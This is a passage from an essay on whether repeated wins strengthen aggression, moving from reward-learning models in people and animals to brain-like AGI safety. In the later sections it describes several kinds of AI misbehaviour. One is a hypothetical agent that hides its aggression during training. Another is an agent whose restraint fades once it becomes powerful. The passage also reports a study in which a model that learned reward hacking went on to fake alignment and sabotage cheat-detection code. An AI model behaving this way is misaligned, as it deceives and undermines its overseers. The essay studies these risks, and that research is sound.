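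A follow-up study, *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (Michely, Eldar and colleagues, 2020), tested 64 healthy volunteers, who each won once and lost once on the wheel. This time the preference for options learned in a better mood appeared across the whole sample. However, half the volunteers were taking the antidepressant citalopram, which strengthened the effect of winning but not of losing. The volunteers' moods fell more after a loss than they rose after a win. If fights affect mood in the same way, this feedback may contribute more to loser effects than to winner effects.

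Other results are mixed. *Misperceiving Momentum* (Moningka and Mason, 2024) compared 21 people with bipolar disorder to 21 without it. Activity in the striatum followed mood-biased prediction errors only in the bipolar group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* reports that raising participants' mood by about 10 points on a 100-point scale did not significantly change reward responses across the sample.

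Outcomes may also affect mood more when they depend on ability. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* reports an average correlation between recent results and mood of 0.08 in a lottery, compared with 0.21 in a quiz. The outcome of a fight also depends on ability, so gambling tasks may underestimate how much winning a fight affects mood.

Even a strong mood effect would not favour aggression in particular. If a winner in a good mood then shares food with a rival, it should find the shared food more rewarding too, and become more inclined to share. Winning would compound aggression only if the agent kept attacking while the mood lasted.

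### Separate learning of benefits and costs

Opponent-actor models replace the single actor with two. One learns the benefits of an action and promotes it, and the other learns its costs and holds it back. Collins and Frank proposed the best-known version in 2014. They based it on two pathways through the striatum, one containing cells with D1 dopamine receptors and the other cells with D2 receptors. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* gives the update rules as

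$$G \leftarrow G + \alpha\,G\,\delta \qquad\qquad N \leftarrow N - \alpha\,N\,\delta$$

where $G$ ("go") is the strength of the benefit pathway for an action and $N$ ("no go") is the strength of the cost pathway. As *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* explains, a critic still supplies the prediction error $\delta$, but each change also depends on the current strength of the pathway. A strong $G$ therefore grows more from the same error than a weak one, which could make wins compound.

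In this example, $G$ and $N$ for attacking both start at 1 and have a learning rate of 0.5. As in the earlier streak of staged wins, the critic starts at 0 and corrects a fifth of each error.

| Win | Prediction error | $G$ after the win | Rise in $G$ | $N$ after the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.8 | 2.10 | 0.600 | 0.30 |
| 3rd | 0.64 | 2.77 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
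| 4th | 0.512 | 3.48 | 0.710 | 0.15 |
| 5th | 0.410 | 4.19 | 0.713 | 0.12 |
| 6th | 0.328 | 4.88 | 0.687 | 0.10 |

Until the fifth, each win adds more to the benefit pathway's strength, $G$, than the one before, even though the prediction errors shrink throughout. After that, the shrinking errors outweigh the growth in $G$, which levels off at about 9. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the gains would shrink from the start.

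Whether this compounding affects behaviour depends on dopamine at the moment of choice. In Collins and Frank's model, high dopamine gives more weight to benefits and low dopamine gives more weight to costs. With equal weights, readiness to attack is $G - N$. It rises by 1.0, 0.80 and 0.77 over the first three wins, so it does not compound, because most of the fall in $N$ comes early. If dopamine is so high that costs hardly count, readiness follows $G$ and compounds for several wins. A winning streak that also raised dopamine would push the agent towards this case.

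Under the same rule, a loss after six wins lowers $G$ by 1.80, more than the last two wins had added, because the critic's prediction is 0.74 and the loss is worth 0. $G$ would grow without limit only if the critic's prediction never approached the value of a win, for example because every win kept producing as large a prediction error as the first.

Evidence for the two pathways comes partly from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* reports that unmedicated patients learn less well from rewards, while their learning from negative feedback stays intact or improves. This fits a model in which dopamine supports learning about benefits. But *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* notes that the causal evidence in people comes mainly from drugs and from patients, whose treatment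 or illness can affect much more than learning.

Researchers also disagree about what the pathways represent. *Many roads to minimizing regret* (Hewson, Jaskir and Frank, 2025) compares a later opponent-actor model with a rival account in which the two pathways represent the average reward and how much rewards vary. In fighting animals, the closest evidence is the earlier finding that silencing D1 cells made mice work less for a fight. This is consistent with a pathway that promotes attack, but it doesn't show that the pathway's strength grows faster with each win.

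### When a winner stops trying anything else

An agent that always attacks stops learning what would happen if it yielded. This can happen with an ordinary learning rule if the agent learns only from the actions it takes.

Suppose attacking is worth 0.5 on average and yielding is worth 0.6, but an unlucky early experience has left the agent's estimate for yielding at 0.2. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will attack forever. It would correct an overestimate of attacking, because it keeps attacking and seeing the results, but it can't correct its underestimate of yielding because it never yields.

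Occasional random choices solve the problem slowly. If the agent chooses at random 10% of the time, it yields in about one contest in twenty. With a learning rate of 0.2, it must yield seven times to raise its estimate for yielding above 0.5, which takes about 140 contests.

Researchers more often study the reverse case, the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that someone who abandons a risky option after a bad result gets no further experience that could reveal its true value. In contests, this would preserve a loser effect. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated learners were most prone to the hot stove effect when they weighted recent results heavily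 or nearly always chose the option they valued most.

Frequent success makes people less likely to check the alternatives. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which two options were equally good, but one appeared more often at first, which led people to think the options differed. When both options won points 25% of the time, people sampled them fairly evenly and corrected the mistake. When both won 75% of the time, people tended to settle on one too early, and the mistake lasted for the whole task. Later experiments have replicated this result. An animal that wins most of its fights, like the second group, has little reason to find out whether yielding would have brought just as much.

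A winner may keep repeating its choice even when it can see the results of a better option. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people chose between options while one of them gradually changed in value. When they saw the results of both options, they chose the better one only 52% of the time if the changing option had improved, compared with 64% if it had declined. When they saw only the result of their own choice, the figures were 44% and 67%. Missing information therefore explains only part of the difference. The bias that Palminteri and colleagues reported could contribute, since people who discount good news about the option they passed over will be slow to notice that it has improved.

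Narrowed experience can keep an agent aggressive long after yielding has become the better choice, for instance because food is plentiful again and rivals have started to share it. But it does not make each win strengthen aggression more than the last, because the agent's estimate of the value of attacking still settles near the actual return.

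## What a brain-like artificial agent would learn from winning

People and animals may have biases that keep aggression growing during a run of wins. An artificial agent designed like a brain could share these biases, or its designers could leave them out. The designers would also choose what the agent finds rewarding. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so any prediction about what one would learn from winning is untested. The most relevant theory comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build such an AGI.

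### A part that learns and a part that rewards

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by whether they learn from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala. Its output is useless at first and becomes useful through experience during a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It supplies innate rewards, which Byrnes calls drives, and can also trigger some actions by itself.

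A squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms but learn different things, partly because the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this account, explaining that a learning machine can learn almost anything and that the steering subsystem determines what it is trained to learn. Programmers would write an artificial agent's steering subsystem, and they could make it reward something no animal has evolved to want, such as an increase in a company's bank balance.

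The brain's steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity. Mice run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird, because the brainstem has a crude detector for such blobs. The genome could not have connected this reaction to the visual cortex's concept of a bird, because the cortex learns that concept after birth, in cells the genome can't specify in advance. Designers who wanted to reward or punish "winning by aggression" would face a similar problem. They would have to find that concept in the agent or base the reward or punishment on a simpler cue that usually goes with it.

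### Credit for thoughts

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as actor-critic learning combined with a model of the world. The agent considers a thought, such as a plan, and learned predictors estimate the reward it will lead to. The agent tends to keep thoughts with high estimates and drop the others. Prediction errors then adjust the predictors, and to a first approximation the credit goes to whatever the agent is thinking when the error occurs.

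What an agent learns from a win therefore depends on how it thinks about the win. If it thinks "I am strong", it attaches value to a different idea than if it thinks "he backed down when I shouted". It can also credit something irrelevant, as a person might credit their lucky underwear for winning a prize.

Suppose an agent repeatedly shoves rival A away from a charging point and gets a reward of 1 each time. Its thought contains three concepts: shoving, rival A, and making others back down. The agent predicts reward by adding up the values of the concepts in its thought. All three values start at 0, and each changes by a tenth of the prediction error.

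| Win | Prediction error | Value of each concept afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 3rd | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 10th | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.33 |

After three wins, the agent gives a value of 0.22 to making others back down. Threatening a stranger will now have some appeal to it, although it has never threatened anyone. Premise 4 holds for this agent because one of its concepts applies to every opponent. If it had thought only about rival A and the charging point, its wins would not have made it more willing to confront a stranger elsewhere.

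Credit for concepts also makes the experiment proposed earlier, in which some animals win only by shoving and others only by biting, harder to interpret. If winning reinforces the idea of making others back down, shoving and biting could increase in both groups. A change in self-assessment would produce the same result, so the experiment could rule out credit for the specific act but not for the broader idea.

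A brain-like agent could become aggressive because it has an innate reward for beating others, because aggression has brought it other rewards, or because it predicts that aggression will work. Past wins affect the agent differently in each case.

### An innate reward for beating others

Byrnes suspects that people have a drive to feel feared. If designers copied this drive into an agent, a win could be rewarding even if the agent gained nothing else. Such an agent would closely fit the first three premises.

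The agent would still need to experience this reward before it wanted more. Byrnes says that he has never taken cocaine and is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it, although he knows it would cause intense feelings. Similarly, an agent could read its own code, see that it rewards winning, and still not want to fight until it had won a fight. Designers could avoid the need for a first win by making the steering subsystem trigger attacks directly, as a mouse's brainstem triggers flight.

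An agent learns nothing from wins it expects, so an innate reward for winning does not make the effect compound. For it to compound, the reward would have to grow, and pride might cause that. Byrnes describes how someone who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers, and then take pride in being a connoisseur. An agent that enjoyed winning and wanted approval might similarly come to admire fighters and take pride in being one. Each win would then bring some pride as well as the original reward. Byrnes does not apply the idea to fighting, and it does not imply that the pride would keep growing.

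Designers could correct this kind of aggression by changing the reward. Byrnes suggests keeping a separate value prediction for each drive, so that designers can see which drives make a plan attractive and change their weights immediately. Suppose an agent predicts that an attack will be worth 0.5 for the electrical power it gains, 0.4 for the pleasure of beating a rival, and −0.6 for the damage it suffers. The total is 0.3, so the agent prefers attacking to doing nothing. If the designers set the weight on beating rivals to zero, the total falls to −0.1 and the agent drops the plan. An agent with only one combined value might have to win many times, with less reward than it predicted, before it stopped attacking.

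### Value learned from what aggression brings

An agent with no innate interest in beating others can still come to like it. The agents in Gathering got no reward for hitting each other, but they learned to shoot because it led to apples. In a brain-like agent, shooting could then become attractive in itself. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, he found himself reaching for it without knowing why. He thinks the brain makes no basic distinction between things it values as means and things it values as ends.

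An agent that repeatedly gains electrical power by beating rivals could similarly learn to value driving them away. This is success-reinforced aggression as defined by the five premises, and it requires past wins. It does not compound under the ordinary learning rule, though a biased learner might behave differently for a while.

This learned value would not always make the agent attack. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem can give a prediction more or less weight depending on the body's current state, which is why even planning to eat cake is unpleasant when a person feels nauseous. An agent with a full battery could therefore immediately lose interest in driving rivals from the charging point, unlike an animal with only a stored preference for attacking.

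Setting the weight on beating rivals to zero would not help here, because the agent learned to value attacking from the reward for electrical power, which it needs to stay charged. It would have to learn that attacking no longer brings reward or that sharing brings more. Learning the latter takes experience of sharing, which an agent that always attacks does not get. Byrnes has suggested labelling each learned preference with the drive it came from, which would at least show designers where a liking for aggression began, but he does not know whether this would work.

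### Planning that predicts aggression will work

A planning agent can attack without ever having won. It can learn from books or from watching others that threats often work, then apply this to its own situation. In the simplest case, it attacks if

$$pG - C > Y$$

where $p$ is its estimated chance of winning, $G$ is the value of the prize, $C$ is the expected cost of fighting, and $Y$ is what it expects from the best peaceful option.

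With $G = 1$, $C = 0.2$ and $Y = 0.35$, the agent attacks only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 55%. If a staged win raises its estimate from 50% to 60%, it switches from never attacking to always attacking. The win causes this switch by changing the agent's assessment of itself, without reinforcing the act of attacking.

Winning can also change the agent's real strength. Suppose its chance of beating a rival is $r/(r+1)$, where $r$ is its resources compared with the rival's, and each win doubles $r$. An agent that starts with a tenth of its rival's resources has a 9% chance of winning. If it keeps winning against rivals of the same strength, its chance rises to 17%, 29%, 44%, 62% and 76%. The increases grow for the first four wins and then shrink. The winner effect therefore compounds for a while even if the agent's liking for aggression never changes. A prize that does not help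 in later fights would have no such effect.

An agent can change its plan to attack without first losing a fight if it learns that its rival is stronger than it thought, or that sharing would bring more. Making the agent afraid of failure or detection is a less reliable way to prevent an attack. Byrnes warns in his notes that a ruthless agent that fears getting caught will wait until it has a very good plan. Such an agent could look peaceful throughout its training and then attack without any earlier rise in aggression.

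An agent that attacks as part of a plan can also learn to like attacking. It may first attack because it calculates that an attack will work, as Byrnes first took out his phone because he wanted to check Twitter. If the attack succeeds, credit assignment can make the idea of attacking appealing in itself, and the agent may remain drawn to it after the original reason is gone.

### Which social drives to copy

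Byrnes's notes assume that someone has already worked out how to build a powerful brain-like AGI, and that it pursues its rewards with no concern for people. He asks what reward function could make it kinder, and looks to human social drives for ideas. He describes four that are relevant:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
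- Approval Reward makes it pleasant when a friend or an admired person thinks well of oneself.
- Schadenfreude Reward reverses sympathy, so that an enemy's suffering is pleasant.
- Provocation Reward reverses approval and makes people want to pick fights with enemies.

Byrnes would copy sympathy and approval and leave out the other two. In his model, the brain treats each person as more of a friend or more of an enemy, and this setting determines the sign of the reward. If a prize is worth 1 and the loser's distress has a weight of 0.7, beating a friend is worth 0.3 and beating an enemy is worth 1.7, so the same circuit can weaken or strengthen what an agent learns from winning. Designers could fix the setting on the friendly side.

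He thinks an agent without spite could still fight bullies, because it could plan to stop them out of sympathy for their victims. His proposal therefore removes some innate rewards for aggression but deliberately leaves planned aggression possible.

Byrnes thinks that people understand others partly by briefly simulating their feelings, and an agent without spite might do this badly because it would lack a major human emotion. Designers might therefore have to include spite at a very low level, or only during training. But if the agent won fights during training, it could learn to value aggression and keep that value after the designers removed the spite. One commenter on the notes also doubts that the friendly and hostile drives can be separated, and expects a more capable system to resist attempts to separate them more strongly.

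Sympathy alone could make an agent pursue human pleasure regardless of what people want, for instance by keeping everyone drugged. Byrnes wants Approval Reward to counter this by making the agent take pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes. The agent would also feel sympathy only for those it regards as having feelings that matter. People sometimes shut out another person's suffering because noticing it is unpleasant. An agent that regularly beat its rivals would often have reason to do the same, and winning could then become more rewarding as its sympathy faded.

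Others question whether safety requires human-like drives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's principles only have to make it behave safely when it actually has a chance to go rogue. It concedes that an agent with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its principles do not rule out. Winning makes this standard harder to meet, because an agent that gains resources will probably have more chances to do serious harm.

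### Why status may not be an innate goal

If people had an innate drive for status, a win could be rewarding simply because it raised the winner's rank. Byrnes rejects the idea of such a drive because status is too abstract for the genome to specify. The steering subsystem would need to pick out the concept of status from everything the cortex has learned, which is the same problem as finding the cells that represent a bird.

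He thinks the brain can solve the easier problem of detecting whether another person has good or bad feelings towards oneself. Approval Reward would then lead people to seek status, but equally to seek credit, avoid blame and follow social norms. Approval Reward also explains why some people stand up for a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. They may care about the judgement of someone they admire, who need not be present or even real.

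If Byrnes is right, an agent with Approval Reward would learn different things from a win depending on its audience. Admiration would strengthen the aggressive acts, and disapproval could weaken them even though they had succeeded. But people may have no special drive to seek status. A child could learn to seek it because other people's opinions affect so much of what the child gets.

Byrnes's argument is about what a genome can build, but programmers could read an agent's rank from a game's records and reward every rise in it. The agent would then have an innate reward for rank, even if no animal does.

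### Restraint under extreme power

Even an agent that learned restraint from human approval might lose that restraint once people could no longer stop it. Byrnes argues both sides in his notes, through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly seek prestige, and argues that a far more powerful agent that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that the powerful agent could find lies that nobody had a realistic chance of discovering, so nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, approval keeps people cooperative only while they have roughly equal power.

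The optimist replies that people also act on pride. Some try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, and they cannot brainwash a cartoon character into approving. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind it, but annoying people hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being an honest person than about avoiding punishment.

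The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional real approval and disapproval, and that people with unchecked power often go badly wrong. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. The optimist adds that even if people do need this feedback, designers might be able to change whatever would make an artificial agent need it.

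Byrnes concludes that some motives could persist under an extreme imbalance of power, but only in an agent with the right design. His evidence is weak, because it consists of introspection and the example of one politician who, as he notes, did not have absolute power. The question matters for an agent that wins repeatedly, because each win can shift power towards it. The agent could learn restraint among equals and then become so powerful that nobody could enforce that restraint.

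### Whether learned reactions stay tied to reward

The pessimist's deeper reason is what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction here is a learned sense that something is good or bad, such as discomfort at the thought of hurting someone. Designers would train these reactions with signals that label things as good or bad, and would then have to decide whether the reactions should keep changing as new signals arrive.

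Suppose the updates continue. An agent has learned to expect disapproval worth −0.5 when it attacks, and attacks bring it 0.35 in other rewards, so the total of −0.15 holds it back. It then becomes powerful enough that nobody dares to object. If it attacks anyway because the stakes are unusually high, the missing disapproval gives a prediction error of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expected disapproval shrinks to −0.4 after one such attack and −0.32 after two. The total for an attack at ordinary stakes is now 0.03, so the agent has a reason to attack even then. It has become more aggressive because its restraint weakened, while the other rewards from attacking stayed at 0.35.

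If the designers stop the updates, the discomfort stays at −0.5 but may no longer apply to all the actions it should. The agent keeps learning about the world and may invent ways of forcing others out that do not resemble anything it learned to classify as an attack. Its discomfort at shoving people would not deter it from using them.

Byrnes finds both options hard to accept. He leans towards continued updates, partly because people already live this way, and hopes that the agent would use foresight to protect the values it cares about. An agent that predicted that unpunished attacks would weaken its restraint could avoid them, but only if it still wanted to be restrained. The plan he prefers, though he expects it to fail, is to build an AGI that loves finding the truth and mainly advises people. This would delay some of the changes that make the dilemma difficult.

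### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people with such worries confuse intelligence with instinct. They contend that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals for whom rank mattered. Artificial intelligence did not evolve this way, so it should have no such wish unless someone builds it in.

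Byrnes agrees with part of this. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that general intelligence doesn't need social instincts, and points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of these instincts but understand the world well. An AGI would therefore lack human social instincts by default. But compassion and guilt are social instincts too, so by the same reasoning an AGI would by default lack the feelings that make people hold back.

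An agent without either set of instincts could still use aggression to achieve other goals. Byrnes makes a similar point about curiosity. An AGI that wants to invent a better solar cell may not need an innate love of discovery, because it can learn that seeking information helps. It could also learn, or work out in advance, that driving off a competitor for materials helps. Zador and LeCun's argument is therefore a strong one against an innate reward for beating others, but it does not rule out learned or planned aggression.

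Designers could add a penalty for harming people. If it worked, it could make aggression a poor choice even for an agent with no compassion. The two sides then disagree mainly about how hard it is to write a penalty that works. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AGI want a complicated thing described in ordinary language.

This dispute is mostly about whether an artificial agent would be aggressive at all. A planning agent could be aggressive from the start, and winning would make it more aggressive only if the win taught it something, gave it resources or weakened its restraint.

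### How far credit for a narrow success can spread

If credit goes to broad ideas, success at one kind of misconduct should encourage other kinds. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found something like this in a large language model, as they report in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where some of these cheats worked, and it learned to use them.

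The model also began to misbehave in ways its training had not rewarded. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, and it cooperated with people who had harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

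How far the misconduct spread depended on how the training instructions described cheating. When they presented it as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other misconduct. In both cases the model received the same kind of reward for the same kind of cheating, so reward for the act alone cannot explain the difference. This fits the idea that reward partly reinforces what an act means to the learner. An agent that sees a win as part of a permitted game might likewise carry less aggression into other settings than one that sees it as getting its way by force.

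The analogy has limits. A language model learns from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and in that writing people who cheat often do other bad things. Reinforcement learning may have made the model act more like such people, without giving credit to an idea in the way Byrnes describes. A brain-like agent might form different associations from its own experience, although it could also learn human ones by reading.

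Cheating on a programming task also involves no opponent. The researchers did not test whether success made the model more likely to win a later contest, and most of the misconduct was deception or sabotage rather than open attack. The experiment does show that, in at least one kind of large network, rewarding a narrow act can change behaviour well beyond that act. Researchers could test for a winner effect by adapting the design proposed for Gathering. They would describe the early contests as a game to some copies of a model and as real conflict to others, then use a different task for the final contest.
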